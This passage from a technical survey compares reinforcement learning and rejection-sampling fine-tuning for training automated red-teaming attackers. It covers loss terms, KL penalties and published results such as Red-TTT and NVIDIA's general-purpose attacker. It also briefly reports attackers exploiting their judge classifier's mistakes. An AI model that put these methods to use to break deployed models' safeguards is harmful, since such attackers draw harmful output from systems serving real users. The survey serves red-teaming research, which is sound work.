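L = (1/C) · Σₜ [ −min( ρₜA, clip(ρₜ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A ) + β · ( e^δₜ − δₜ − 1 ) ],

where the sum runs over the prompt's tokens. Training minimizes L.

**The clipped term** is PPO's clipped objective with ε = 0.2, negated because training minimizes the loss. The ratio ρₜ is the probability of token t under the current attacker divided by its probability under the attacker that generated the batch. At the first step every ratio is 1, so a gradient step on this term is a basic policy-gradient step. Clipping starts to have an effect in later steps on the same batch, as the ratios move away from 1. Each batch supplies up to 64 steps of eight prompts each.

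**The KL term** compares the current attacker with the original, untrained attacker. Here δₜ is the logarithm of the ratio of the token's probability under the original model to its probability under the current attacker. The expression in parentheses is zero when the two probabilities are equal and positive otherwise. It is 0.19 for a token whose probability has doubled from the original model and 0.31 for one whose probability has halved. Averaged over tokens drawn from the current attacker, it equals the KL divergence from the original model. The weight β is 0.005.

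This estimate can become very large, because a token that has become 1,000 times less likely than under the original model contributes about 992. A few such tokens may explain the spikes in Tava's follow-up experiment, where the average stayed below 3 in most updates but reached 192 and 2,562 in the first two updates of one run. In a run with half the learning rate, the average never exceeded 1.2 in the first 19 updates, but the attacker learned more slowly. After 12 updates, 16% of its test prompts succeeded, compared with 50% at the full rate.

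**The constant C** is 300, the maximum prompt length in tokens. Many versions of GRPO divide by each prompt's own length instead. With that divisor, a failed prompt with an advantage of −0.38 gets a weight of −0.0076 per token if it has 50 tokens but only −0.0013 if it has 300. Training therefore discourages long failures less, and the attacker drifts toward longer prompts. A constant divisor removes this bias. Prompts still grew to between 1.2 and 2.1 times their original average length in Tava's first study, so something else about longer prompts must have helped the attacker.

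### Setting the KL penalty

Clipping limits the change made with one batch, but many small changes can still add up to a large one. The KL penalty counters this by pulling the attacker back toward its starting model throughout training.

The formula for the ideal KL-regularized attacker, π₀ · exp(r/α), shows how much the penalty strength α matters. If 4% of the starting model's prompts succeed and scores are 0 or 1, the ideal attacker succeeds 10% of the time with α at 1, 86% with α at 0.2, and practically always with α at 0.005. The attacker barely improves if the penalty is too strong, but a penalty that is too weak lets it abandon almost everything the starting model would have written, including fluent language, in favor of whatever scores best.

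Perez and colleagues' loss was a weighted average of the KL penalty and the A2C loss. They tested three weights on the penalty, which the table lists. Higher Self-BLEU means more repetition.

| Attacker | Offensive replies | Self-BLEU | Share of three-word sequences that are unique |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 8.7% | 49.8 | 61.6% |
| KL weight 0.40 | 13.9% | 51.8 | 60.5% |
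| KL weight 0.35 | 27.7% | 79.3 | 33.3% |
| KL weight 0.30 | 42.3% | 84.4 | 23.3% |

With the weight at 0.40, the attacker drew more offensive replies than before, with little loss of variety. Cutting the weight to 0.35 doubled the rate of offensive replies but made the questions far more repetitive, and at 0.30, 78% of the questions contained the word "invisible". The useful range was evidently narrow, and a developer who tried only one of these values would have judged the method very differently depending on which one it was.

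### What RedRFT found about implementation

Other settings matter too. *RedRFT* (Zheng, Ma and colleagues, 2025) rebuilt five published attackers on the same PPO code so that they differed only in their novelty bonuses and constraints. The attacker was GPT-2, a small model from 2019, and wrote at most ten tokens per prompt. The targets were GPT-2 and a version of it trained to follow instructions, and a hate-speech classifier scored their replies. Each configuration had three runs with different random seeds, and each run used 50,000 queries.

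Collecting 256 prompts at a time and updating on 16 of them at each step worked better than using batches of 64 in most experiments, probably because a larger batch represents the attacker's prompts better. Collecting 64 prompts and updating on 32 at each step was so unstable that Zheng and colleagues left that setting out.

They also conclude that low-rank adapters and the KL term are both necessary. A low-rank adapter (LoRA) is a small set of extra weights that the developer trains while freezing the original ones. It also makes the KL term easier to compute, because switching the adapter off recovers the starting model. But the main ablation supports a weaker conclusion. Removing the KL term alone made little difference to CRT, an attacker that earns a bonus for novel prompts, while removing both the KL term and the adapter made it perform much worse. An adapter limits how the weights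 can change, so it may partly substitute for the KL penalty. The KL weight was also only 0.001, which may be why removing the term had little effect.

CRT subtracts a fixed multiple of a gibberish score from its reward, while DiveR-CT maximizes harm and novelty subject to a limit on the average gibberish score. DiveR-CT's weight on gibberish, called a Lagrange multiplier, rises while the attacker exceeds the limit and falls while it stays within it. DiveR-CT did better than CRT, which Zheng and colleagues attribute to the constraint. But the two attackers also calculate novelty differently, so the constraint may not explain the whole improvement. The multiplier tended to swing back and forth with the usual update rule, and a gentler rule steadied it.

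All these results come from very short prompts and a model far smaller than current attackers. The need for large batches seems likely to carry over to longer prompts and larger models, since it follows from the noise in the gradient. The finding about adapters is less certain to carry over.

### Why two PPO attackers may not be comparable

Zheng and colleagues built their benchmark because small differences in implementation made existing attackers hard to compare. Two attackers that both use PPO can differ in their starting model, reward scale, value model, KL weight, batch size and number of updates per batch. A gap in their results may come from any of these rather than the idea the newer attacker was meant to test.

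The benchmark mislabels Perez and colleagues' attacker as a PPO method, although they used A2C. The benchmark's version also replaces their 280-billion-parameter model with GPT-2 and uses a different reward, so its score is weak evidence about the original.

KL weights are also hard to compare. Perez and colleagues used 0.3 to 0.4, Zheng and colleagues used 0.001, and Tava used 0.005, but a weight's effect depends on the size of the rewards, whether the developer standardizes them, and where the penalty enters the calculation. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, GRPO normally includes the penalty in the loss, whereas PPO implementations often subtract it from the reward before calculating advantages.

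The same code can produce quite different attackers. Tava's first study ran one GRPO configuration three times, changing only the random seed, which also determined the training behaviors. Over all of training, 33.5%, 17.3% and 25.2% of the attacks succeeded in the three runs. A developer who ran each method only once could easily mistake a difference of that size for an advantage of one algorithm over another.

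## What the two updates share and where they differ

When scores are 0 or 1, the first fine-tuning step on a fresh set of successes moves the attacker in the same direction as a policy-gradient step without a baseline. The methods differ in what they do after that step, how much weight they give each behavior, and whether failed prompts affect the update.

### The shared first step

Suppose the attacker writes N prompts and S of them succeed. A policy gradient without a baseline multiplies each prompt's ∇log π by its score and averages over all N. Failures score zero and drop out, which leaves

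(1/N) · Σ ∇log π(x | b),

where the sum runs over the successes. Fine-tuning raises the average log-probability of the successes, so its first step follows

(1/S) · Σ ∇log π(x | b).

Both updates use the same sum and differ only in step length. If 64 of 1,600 prompts succeed, the fine-tuning step is 25 times as long as the policy-gradient step, and dividing its learning rate by 25 makes the two identical. *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* (Russo, 2026) proves the general result that, at the attacker's current weights, the fine-tuning gradient equals the policy gradient divided by the success rate.

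This holds only while the samples come from the current attacker. After one step, a strict policy gradient needs new samples, while fine-tuning continues on the old ones because it trains the attacker to reproduce the distribution of the earlier attacker's successes. Russo therefore treats the basic policy gradient as a special case of filtering in which the developer samples again after every step.

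A proof in *Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) shows how the two objectives diverge as the attacker changes during training. Let u be a prompt's current probability divided by its probability when the attacker wrote the batch. The expected reward is the average of r · u over the batch, while fine-tuning in effect maximizes the average of r · (1 + log u). The fine-tuning objective is never larger than the expected reward, and for a successful prompt the two are equal only when u is 1. A successful prompt that has become five times as likely counts for 5 in the expected reward but only 2.6 in the fine-tuning objective, and one that has become a fifth as likely counts for 0.2 and −0.6, respectively. Fine-tuning therefore gives the attacker less credit for making one successful prompt more likely and penalizes it more for making another less likely.

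### How much each behavior counts

Developers train the attacker on many behaviors at once. Let p be the attacker's success rate on a behavior. Averaged over samples, each method's update is a weighted sum of the gradients ∇p across behaviors, but the two methods use different weights.

If the developer pools all successes, each behavior contributes successes in proportion to p. The average ∇log π of a success is ∇p/p, so the factors of p cancel and each behavior's ∇p has weight 1. If the developer keeps the same number of successes for each behavior, the 1/p remains as the weight. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the scores, which is √(p(1 − p)) when scores are 0 or 1, so its weight is 1/√(p(1 − p)).

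| Success rate p | Pooled successes | Equal number kept per behavior | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1 | 100 | 10.1 |
| 0.10 | 1 | 10 | 3.3 |
| 0.50 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.90 | 1 | 1.1 | 3.3 |

In *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, Davis and Recht (2025) give the objective that each set of weights corresponds to. Pooling maximizes the average of p, using equal numbers maximizes the average of log p, and GRPO approximately maximizes the average of 2 · arcsin(√p).

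In the table, GRPO's weight on ∇p is highest for very hard and very easy behaviors, but ∇p itself shrinks toward both extremes. If a single parameter sets the log-odds of success, ∇p is p(1 − p), and the push on a behavior is p(1 − p) times the behavior's weight. With GRPO, a behavior with p = 0.01 then gets about a fifth of the push that one with p = 0.5 gets. With pooled successes it gets about a twenty-fifth, and with equal numbers it gets about twice the push of the p = 0.5 behavior. This is why *Asymmetric Prompt Weighting for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) describes GRPO as de-emphasizing hard and easy cases.

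The weight of 1/p also assumes that the developer samples each behavior until it yields enough successes. With a fixed number n of samples, and no update for a behavior without successes, Davis and Recht's formula gives a weight of

(1 − (1 − p)ⁿ)/p.

When the success probability p is 0.01 and each group has n = 16 samples, rejection sampling's weight is 14.9 instead of 100, because 85% of the groups contain no success. GRPO's weight falls from 10.1 to about 3.7 for the same reason.

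This rule has a useful interpretation in terms of ASR@k. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) expands log p into a series whose terms are failure rates over k attempts. With n samples per behavior, averaging the update within each behavior raises

ASR@1 + ASR@2/2 + … + ASR@n/n,

while pooling raises only ASR@1. A developer who worries about persistent adversaries therefore has a reason to give each behavior equal influence instead of pooling all successes.

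Davis and Recht see no general reason to prefer one objective over another. For a single behavior, all the objectives have the same maximum, and an attacker flexible enough to succeed on every behavior would maximize all of them. The weights they give to different behaviors matter when training is short or when progress on one behavior reduces success on another.

### An example with two attack patterns

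Pooling successful prompts and taking equal numbers from each behavior differ only in how they weight the behaviors. Filtering also changes the mix of prompts within each behavior. Suppose an attacker writes pattern A with probability 0.10 and pattern B with probability 0.90. Because the target samples its replies at random, A succeeds 50% of the time and B succeeds 10% of the time. The attacker's attack success rate (ASR) is 0.05 + 0.09 = 14%.

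Pattern A accounts for 0.05/0.14, or 36%, of the successes, so an attacker that fits these successes perfectly writes A with probability 0.36. Each further round multiplies the odds of A against B by 5, the ratio of their success rates.

| Round | Odds of A to B | Probability of A | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 : 9 | 0.10 | 14% |
| 1 | 5 : 9 | 0.36 | 24% |
| 2 | 25 : 9 | 0.74 | 39% |
| 3 | 125 : 9 | 0.93 | 47% |

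In general, k rounds of perfectly fitted filtering give each prompt a probability proportional to

π₀(x) · s(x)ᵏ,

where s(x) is its success rate. Brun and Sun (2026) derive this in *On the Convergence of Success Conditioning for Policy Optimization* and prove that the process converges to the best patterns the starting attacker can write. *Reward-Weighted Regression Converges to a Global Optimum* (2021) had analyzed an equivalent update for an older algorithm. A pattern with zero starting probability stays at zero, however well it would work.

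The speed depends on how much the success rates differ. Russo shows that the relative gain from one round equals the variance of the success rates divided by the square of their mean. Here that is 0.0144/0.0196, or 73%, which raises the ASR from 14% to 24%. If B succeeded 45% of the time instead of 10%, the attacker would need 35 rounds, rather than four, to come within one percentage point of the best possible ASR.

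Repeated filtering narrows a perfectly fitted attacker only because some prompts work more reliably than others. If every prompt either always worked or never worked, the first round would remove all the failures without changing the relative probabilities of the working prompts, and later rounds would change nothing, since 1ᵏ is 1 and 0ᵏ is 0.

The KL-regularized optimum has a similar form. It is proportional to π₀(x) · exp(s(x)/α), so it multiplies the odds of A against B by exp(0.4/α). That factor is 5 when α is about 0.25, so one round of filtering produces the same attacker as training to the optimum with that penalty. Three rounds match an α of about 0.083.

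The two updates no longer match with more patterns, because filtering depends on ratios of success rates and the KL-regularized optimum depends on differences. If a pattern C succeeds 90% of the time, one round of filtering multiplies its odds against A by 1.8, while the optimum with α = 0.25 multiplies them by about 5. A pattern that never works disappears after one round of filtering, but the KL-regularized attacker still writes it sometimes. The general correspondence follows from a lemma by Anil and colleagues, which shows that filtering solves a KL-regularized problem with the logarithm of the acceptance probability as the reward. Since sᵏ equals exp(k · log s), k rounds are equivalent to a reward of log s with α = 1/k, so each round in effect weakens the penalty.

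With a KL term, GRPO's tie to the starting model doesn't weaken in this way. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) finds, in an idealized analysis, that after every round each output's probability is its probability under the starting model multiplied by one factor for all successes or another for all failures. These factors change with the success rate but don't accumulate across rounds. If the KL weight is very small, however, they can be so large that the KL term has little practical effect.

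### What failures, fresh samples and clipping add

For scores of 0 or 1, *RL in Name Only?* (2025) argues, GRPO amounts to weighted fine-tuning on both successes and failures, with negative weights for the failures. It's tempting to conclude that failures contain information that successes lack. On average, they don't. Because the average of ∇log π over all of the attacker's prompts is zero,

p · g₁ + (1 − p) · g₀ = 0,

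where g₁ is the average gradient of a success and g₀ that of a failure. Pushing down failures and pushing up successes therefore move the attacker in the same direction, provided the samples are fresh and unlimited.

The difference matters in practice because real batches are small. If 2 of 16 prompts succeed, fine-tuning raises the probability of those two and lowers that of all other prompts, including working prompts the attacker didn't sample. A policy-gradient update that lowers the probability of the 14 failures frees probability for all other prompts, including the working ones the attacker missed. Repeated steps on the same batch widen this difference.

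Using failures makes training unstable when samples are old. Maximum-likelihood training on successes has a bounded objective because no probability can exceed 1, but the log-probability of a failure can fall without limit, so repeated updates can wreck the model. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) notes that removing the failures makes the objective bounded and training stable, which gives filtering an advantage when a developer wants to reuse stored attacks.

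Policy-gradient methods manage this risk by sampling new prompts often and by clipping. Ordinary fine-tuning on the kept prompts has no clipping and keeps raising their probability for as many passes as the developer chooses. But a developer can add clipping to filtered training, or sample and filter a new batch before every step.

### Controlled tests on reasoning tasks

Researchers have compared the two methods most carefully on mathematics and programming. In *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning*, Xiong, Yao and colleagues (2025) trained two models on a pool of about 860,000 math problems. In each iteration, the model wrote four solutions to each of 1,024 problems. They call repeated rejection sampling fine-tuning RAFT, and their RAFT++ adds PPO's probability ratio and clipping. They tuned every method separately and averaged accuracy over three benchmarks.

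| Method | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 23.6% | 13.1% |
| RAFT | 52.3% | 25.9% |
| RAFT++ | 56.1% | 27.6% |
| Basic policy gradient | 53.9% | 24.2% |
| PPO | 52.5% | 26.9% |
| GRPO | 56.3% | 28.4% |

RAFT++ learned faster than GRPO at first and finished within a point of it. Its progress slowed around iteration 100, and GRPO later overtook it. Over the same period, RAFT++'s entropy, a measure of how unpredictable the model's next token is, fell much faster than GRPO's. Xiong and colleagues conclude that a model trained only on successes soon stops trying different solutions. When they raised the upper clipping limit from 0.2 to 0.28, which lets unlikely tokens gain more probability, entropy fell less and RAFT++ improved in the later stages.

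Another experiment tested which features of GRPO make it better than the basic policy gradient, which scored solutions +1 or −1 without a baseline. Dropping problems on which all four solutions had failed helped most. On those problems, the basic update makes all four solutions less likely without indicating a better one. GRPO ignores these problems automatically, but so does rejection sampling, so this result can't explain GRPO's lead over RAFT++. Dividing by the standard deviation of the rewards made little difference, which suggests that the exact weighting of problems mattered little in this experiment.

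Weighting mattered far more in *Aletheia* (Venkatkrishna, Paul and Gurevych, 2026), which trained models to pick the one correct program from a list of two to five. It compared GRPO with RAFT at 1.5, 7 and 14 billion parameters, and GRPO led by about 12.6 points at every size. RAFT's training reward rose steadily in the smallest model but leveled off or fell in the larger ones.

Before choosing a version of RAFT for this comparison, Venkatkrishna and colleagues tried three on the 14-billion-parameter model. Training on every correct response gave 51.2% accuracy. Adding the probability ratio and clipping gave 60.4%, and keeping at most five correct responses per group gave 67.2%. The cap's 16-point gain over training on every correct response is larger than the remaining gap to GRPO, which reached 80.5%. They attribute the poor result without a cap to overfitting on easy examples. Comparing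 GRPO with the uncapped version would have exaggerated the value of learning from failures.

Both methods in *Aletheia* drew new samples after every update, so fresher samples can't explain GRPO's lead. The obvious explanation is that GRPO also learns from failed attempts, but it differed in other ways too: it had a small KL penalty, a penalty for overlong responses and half the learning rate of rejection sampling. Each configuration was run only once.

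Chaudhry ran three seeds per configuration and used 27 trial runs to tune rejection sampling fine-tuning, but used a published recipe for GRPO without tuning it. With 19,200 samples for each method, GRPO still led by 8.4 points when training on easy problems and 9.2 on a mix. On the problems with mixed outcomes, GRPO led a single round of filtering by 10.9 points, while three rounds of filtering led a single round by 3.2. More frequent sampling therefore seems to explain part of the gap, though the three-round version also took more training steps.

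Clipping and the KL penalty can't explain the rest of the difference, because Chaudhry set the KL weight to zero and made one update per batch. The remaining possible explanations are learning from failures, refreshing the samples 300 times instead of three, a higher learning rate, and the balance between easy and hard problems. That balance could matter because Chaudhry didn't cap the number of solutions per problem, and most of GRPO's gain over the untrained model came from hard problems.

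GRPO mainly made the model more reliable. With 64 attempts per problem, the untrained model solved 98% of the 100 problems in this test, and the GRPO models solved about 96%.

Other studies separate successes from failures more directly. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning* (2025) trained models on either successes or failures alone. Training on successes improved the first attempt but gave weaker results over many attempts, while training on failures preserved much more entropy. GRPO and PPO fell between the two. *Rethinking Sample Polarity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) found the same pattern in entropy but concluded that training needs both kinds of sample and that using only failures helps only certain models.

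### Will the results carry over to attackers?

The derivations should apply to adversarial prompts because they use only scores and probabilities. Tava trained attackers with the same kind of loss and 0-or-1 reward as the reasoning studies. The entropy results also extend beyond problems with a single right answer. *EAPO* (2026) found that training only on successes quickly reduced entropy in open-ended question answering. In *AsyncWebRL* (2026), which trained agents to use websites, entropy fell from 0.057 to 0.010 with RAFT++ but settled near 0.025 with GRPO. Clipping was equally rare in both runs, although the study didn't isolate the effect of training on failures.

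The size of GRPO's advantage is harder to predict. It was under one point with Xiong and colleagues' 860,000 problems and about ten with Chaudhry's 100. Rejection sampling may do worse when the model trains repeatedly on the same few tasks, and lists of behaviors for red teaming are usually short. If so, GRPO's advantage in training attackers would probably be closer to Chaudhry's result than to Xiong's. But the two studies differ in many other ways, including how often they refreshed the samples.

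Training attackers also has complications that training on mathematics lacks. A judge can misclassify a harmless reply as a success, and a weak prompt can succeed once by luck. A math problem needs only one correct solution, but a red team wants many different attacks, so losing entropy is harmful in itself as well as an obstacle to further learning. Learning from failures doesn't prevent that harm, since Tava's GRPO attackers also became less varied.

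Attacker studies have not yet compared the two updates with adequate controls. Perez and colleagues began reinforcement learning from an attacker they had already fine-tuned on successes, so their results combine the effects of both methods. Bullwinkel and colleagues show prompts from their GRPO attackers beside prompts from the untrained models, which illustrates the effect of training but not the effect of the choice of algorithm. A direct test would train the same starting attacker both ways, with equal numbers of samples and a cap on successes per behavior. It would also include a version of GRPO that ignores failures.

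## Attack strength in the published comparisons

In almost every published test, attackers trained with policy gradients succeed more often than the baseline attackers. But the baselines had at most one round of fine-tuning, and many had none. The results are therefore good evidence that reinforcement learning strengthens an attacker, but weak evidence that it works better than repeated rounds of rejection sampling.

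### The founding comparison

Perez and colleagues tried four ways of generating questions to draw offensive replies from a chatbot based on Gopher, a 280-billion-parameter model. Gopher also wrote the questions. A smaller version of Gopher, fine-tuned on conversations in which people had tried to provoke chatbots, judged the replies.

"Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models" first prompted an untrained attacker for questions to ask someone, until it had half a million different ones. The chatbot gave offensive replies to 18,444 of them, or 3.7%. The paper's other three methods all built on these questions.

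The second method, few-shot prompting, leaves the attacker's weights unchanged and adds five of the earlier questions to its prompt as examples. The chance of picking a question is proportional to exp(r/T), where r is the judge's probability that the reply was offensive. With T at 0.1, a question that scored 0.9 is about 3,000 times as likely to be picked as one that scored 0.1. The third method fine-tunes the attacker on 90% of the 18,444 successes, in a single pass. The fourth trains the fine-tuned attacker further with A2C, at three strengths of the KL penalty.

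The table gives results for 2,598 questions per method, the number available from human adversaries. Higher Self-BLEU means more repetition.

| Source of the questions | Offensive replies | Offensive questions | Self-BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained attacker | 3.7% | 2.3% | 42.3 |
| Few-shot prompting | 7.7% | 7.1% | 44.3 |
| One round of filtering | 8.7% | 9.0% | 49.8 |
| Filtering, then A2C, KL weight 0.40 | 13.9% | 13.5% | 51.8 |
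| Filtering, then A2C, KL weight 0.35 | 27.7% | 19.5% | 79.3 |
| Filtering, then A2C, KL weight 0.30 | 42.3% | 18.9% | 84.4 |
| Human adversaries | 11.7% | 35.6% | 48.5 |

With the weakest penalty, the A2C attacker drew offensive replies almost five times as often as the filtered attacker, but most of its questions contained the same word. With the strongest penalty, the A2C attacker lost little variety, and its rate of offensive replies was only 5.2 percentage points higher than the filtered attacker's. The second comparison is a fairer measure of what A2C added, because a developer could also make a filtered attacker stronger by letting it become more repetitive.

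Offensive questions alone can't explain the 42.3% rate of offensive replies. Even if every offensive question from that attacker had drawn an offensive reply, those questions would account for only 18.9 percentage points. At least 23.4 points therefore came from inoffensive questions, which means at least 29% of those questions drew offensive replies. For the untrained attacker, that share was at most 3.8%.

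The design favored reinforcement learning in several ways. A2C training started from an attacker already trained by filtering, so the experiment can't show what A2C would have achieved from the untrained model. Filtering also ran for only one round of light training, a single pass over the training set that took about 260 updates of 64 questions each. Perez and colleagues stopped after one pass to preserve variety, and they chose the learning rate by how well the attacker predicted held-out successful questions rather than by how often its new questions worked.

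One round of filtering multiplied the attacker's success rate by 2.35. If each of two more rounds had done the same, the rate would have reached 48%, higher than any A2C attacker's. The gains would probably have shrunk from round to round, but this calculation illustrates why one round is weak evidence of the method's limit.

Compute wasn't matched either. Filtering required half a million questions, each with a reply and a score. The published settings for A2C include the batch size but not the number of updates, so the two methods' sample counts can't be compared.

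In a smaller experiment in the same work, Perez and colleagues tested selection without any training. They repeated few-shot prompting with a 7-billion-parameter attacker and set T to 0.001, so that almost all the examples were top-scoring questions. The attacker's questions drew offensive replies 13.4% of the time, about as often as those of the A2C attacker with the strongest penalty. They were also much more varied, with a Self-BLEU of 33.7, but 36.1% of them were offensive themselves, compared with 13.5% of the A2C attacker's questions.

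### A replication with small models

*No Offense Taken* (Srivastava, Ahuja and Mukku, 2023) repeated the experiment with public models. The attacker was GPT-2 Large (about 770 million parameters), and the main target was the chatbot BlenderBot. The paper used PPO instead of the original study's A2C.

They also varied the training data by fine-tuning one attacker on the untrained model's successful attacks and another on successful attacks from few-shot prompting. They then trained each attacker further with PPO. They also measured how often two other chatbots gave offensive replies.

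| Target | Fine-tuned on untrained model's successes | Then PPO | Fine-tuned on few-shot successes | Then PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BlenderBot | 3.7% | 4.2% | 42.1% | 68.9% |
| BART chatbot | 2.3% | 4.9% | 48.4% | 74.5% |
| Twitter chatbot | 2.9% | 5.5% | 34.6% | 44.9% |

PPO raised the success rate in every case, but on BlenderBot it added less than half a point for the weaker attacker and 27 points for the stronger one, likely because the weaker attacker succeeded too rarely for PPO to learn much.

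The choice of data mattered more than the choice of algorithm. The few-shot data was selected twice using the judge's scores, first to choose examples for the prompt and then to choose which of the resulting questions to keep. An attacker fine-tuned only on this data succeeded against BlenderBot ten times as often as the PPO attacker with the weaker start. This is not a fair test of PPO, which might have done better with more training, but it suggests that a second stage of selection can help more than switching to reinforcement learning.

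The strongest attacker was also repetitive, with one sexual word appearing in 83% of its lines. Srivastava and colleagues had already noticed such words in the few-shot data, so PPO wasn't the only cause. The ranking also depended on the judge. When they counted replies on sensitive topics such as drugs or politics instead of offensive replies, PPO from the weaker start scored 44.7%, compared with 51.2% for fine-tuning alone.

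### Red-TTT: training during the attack

The attackers described so far are trained before they attack. Red-TTT, by Hu and colleagues, trains the attacker during its attack on a single behavior. The attacker writes eight prompts, the target answers them, and the scores determine one policy-gradient step on a small adapter. The updated attacker then writes the next eight. Red-TTT resets the adapter after 15 rounds, or 120 prompts, so the attack on the next behavior starts from the original attacker.

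The baseline is frozen best-of-n search with 120 prompts from the same attacker. Averaged over all tests, Red-TTT broke 72.4% of behaviors and frozen search broke 55.9%. Red-TTT led by 9 to 23 percentage points in all 12 combinations of three starting attackers and four targets. All three attackers use the same 7-billion-parameter model. The table averages their results over the four targets.

| Starting attacker | One attempt | Frozen search, 120 prompts | Red-TTT, 120 prompts |
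|---|---|---|---|
| Simple prompt, no attack training | 5.5% | 38.1% | 57.3% |
| ReNeLLM, a fixed rewriting procedure | 10.0% | 68.3% | 80.9% |
| Jailbreak-R1, trained earlier by reinforcement learning | 10.1% | 61.4% | 79.0% |

The two methods therefore start from the same attacker and generate the same number of prompts, so this comparison is better controlled than those in the earlier studies. But the baseline never fine-tunes the attacker, so the experiment shows that updating the attacker works better than leaving it unchanged, but can't show that a policy gradient is the best way to update it.

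Among the frozen attackers, Jailbreak-R1, which had earlier been trained with reinforcement learning, succeeded on 23 percentage points more of the behaviors than the attacker with a simple prompt. ReNeLLM did better still, though its model had no attack training, so a good search procedure can evidently improve an attacker as much as training does.

#### Plain GRPO gave almost no gain

Hu and colleagues changed one component of Red-TTT at a time, using the simply prompted attacker against Llama-3-8B. The full method broke 66.0% of behaviors, and frozen search broke 49.0%. Red-TTT with GRPO's usual way of calculating advantages broke 50.0%. The test used 200 behaviors, so the one-point difference between GRPO and frozen search is two behaviors, which is well within chance.

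Red-TTT replaces GRPO's advantage with

Aᵢ = exp(βrᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(βrⱼ) − 1/n,

where n is the number of prompts in the update and β rises from 0.33 in the first round to 5 in the last. Each update uses the eight new prompts and, once they are available, two of the best from earlier rounds. Suppose that one of these ten prompts scores 1.0, another scores 0.6 and the rest score zero. GRPO gives the second-best prompt about half the advantage of the best one. Red-TTT in its last round gives it about a fiftieth, so nearly all the upward push goes to the best prompt.

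This makes the update resemble rejection sampling, since best-of-n selection also keeps only the top prompt and filtered training commonly reuses old successes. The remaining difference is that Red-TTT still lowers the probability of the other prompts. It's quite possible that fine-tuning on the best prompt of each round would have produced much of the gain, but the ablations didn't include this.

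The gain was also sensitive to the training setup. The success rate fell to 46.0% without the replayed prompts, and to the same level with three rounds of 40 prompts instead of 15 rounds of eight. Adding a KL penalty stopped the attacker from making any progress from failure to success. Accidental tuning to one test case, a risk with a method this sensitive, is unlikely to explain the whole effect because the method led in all 12 combinations.

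#### How much of the lead survives a different judge

The classifier that decided whether an attack succeeded also supplied part of Red-TTT's reward, so the attacker could have learned to exploit the classifier's mistakes. To check this, Hu and colleagues had Gemini 3 Flash rescore the replies obtained from the simply prompted attacker.

| Judge | Frozen search | Red-TTT | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|
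| Original criterion | 38.1% | 57.3% | 19.1 points |
| Gemini with the original classifier's instructions | 25.3% | 34.5% | 9.3 points |
| Gemini with a stricter definition of harm | 18.0% | 25.5% | 7.5 points |

These are averages over the four targets. Red-TTT stayed ahead on every target under both sets of instructions, so the improvement is real. Its lead in percentage points fell by more than half, but its relative lead changed less. Red-TTT succeeded about 1.4 times as often as frozen search under Gemini and 1.5 times as often under the original criterion. The largest drop was on gpt-oss-20b, where Red-TTT's success rate fell from 47.5% to 7.5%.

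The original criterion also rejected any reply that contained a phrase from a list of refusals, which included ordinary words such as "never" and "cannot". In a separate test against Llama-3-8B that used the classifier alone, frozen search scored 64.5% and Red-TTT 77.5%, narrowing Red-TTT's lead from 17 points to 13.

#### What the equal budget leaves out

The budget of 120 counts only the prompts the attacker writes, but Red-TTT queries the target model twice for each prompt because part of the reward comes from the target model's grade of its own reply. The extra queries probably explain little of Red-TTT's lead. Against Llama-3-8B, frozen search needed about 2,000 prompts to match Red-TTT's 66%, a gain of about four points for each doubling. At that rate, doubling frozen search's prompts would close about a quarter of the 17-point gap.

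Hu and colleagues also report that Red-TTT succeeded on 23% to 69% of the behaviors on which frozen search failed. A second frozen search would also have succeeded on some of these, because sampling is random. For the simply prompted attacker against Llama-3-8B, the four-point gain from doubling the search corresponds to about 8% of the behaviors that the first search missed.

### NVIDIA's general-purpose attacker

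A developer may want an attacker that works on behaviors it wasn't trained on. In *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model*, Padmakumar, Derczynski and colleagues (2026) used GRPO to train one at NVIDIA, starting from Qwen3-8B. They took their goals from garak, an open-source tool for finding weaknesses in language models. The 15 training goals mostly involved abusive or sexual text. The unseen goals were technical, such as getting the target to write malware or import nonexistent software packages.

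For each goal, a large model wrote specific examples, possible disguises for the request and five yes-or-no questions for judging the reply. The attacker received a goal, an example and a disguise, and earned 1 for a successful attack, 0 for a failed one and −0.2 for output in the wrong format. The test on unseen goals measured success with garak's own detectors, which mostly search for text patterns and had not been used to train the attacker.

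On the training goals, the success rate rose from 33.9% for the untrained model to 85%. On unseen goals, it rose from 20.87% to 37.8% with the best trained attacker. This attacker was the best of those trained against Qwen3-8B, which was also one of the two test targets. Padmakumar and colleagues chose among attackers by their success on a validation set of training goals, and the attacker with the highest validation score overall succeeded 29.35% of the time on unseen goals. Choosing by validation score would therefore have gained 8.5 points on unseen goals instead of 17.

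The detectors could undercount or overcount successful attacks. The malware detector missed code in languages it didn't cover, such as PowerShell, and it could count code as a success even when the target had refused the harmful part. On some unseen goals, both the untrained and trained attackers scored zero because the automatically written instructions no longer matched what the detector checked for.

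As in Red-TTT, the baseline had no fine-tuning. It also had only one attempt per test prompt, whereas the trained attacker had written about 181,000 attacks in each pass through the training data. If the untrained model had the same 20.87% chance of success on every prompt, two attempts would succeed 37% of the time, about the same as one attempt by the best trained attacker. Success rates varied widely across goals, so a second attempt would add less than that, but the comparison still depends heavily on the number of attempts.

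Successful attacks from the untrained model were slightly more varied than those from the best attackers trained with GRPO. Among the trained attackers, those that succeeded more often also tended to produce more varied attacks. Padmakumar and colleagues then added a reward for attacks that differed from a fixed set generated by the untrained model. In one configuration, this slightly lowered success on training goals, raised it on unseen goals, and made successful attacks more varied than the untrained model's. In the configuration that had worked best without the extra reward, training collapsed and the attacker rarely succeeded.

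The researchers couldn't explain the collapse. Each configuration had only one run, so it may have been bad luck or a poor balance between the two rewards. One of these rewards compares new attacks with old ones but not with one another, so an attacker that wrote the same unusual prompt every time could still earn it.

### Other attackers compared with their starting points

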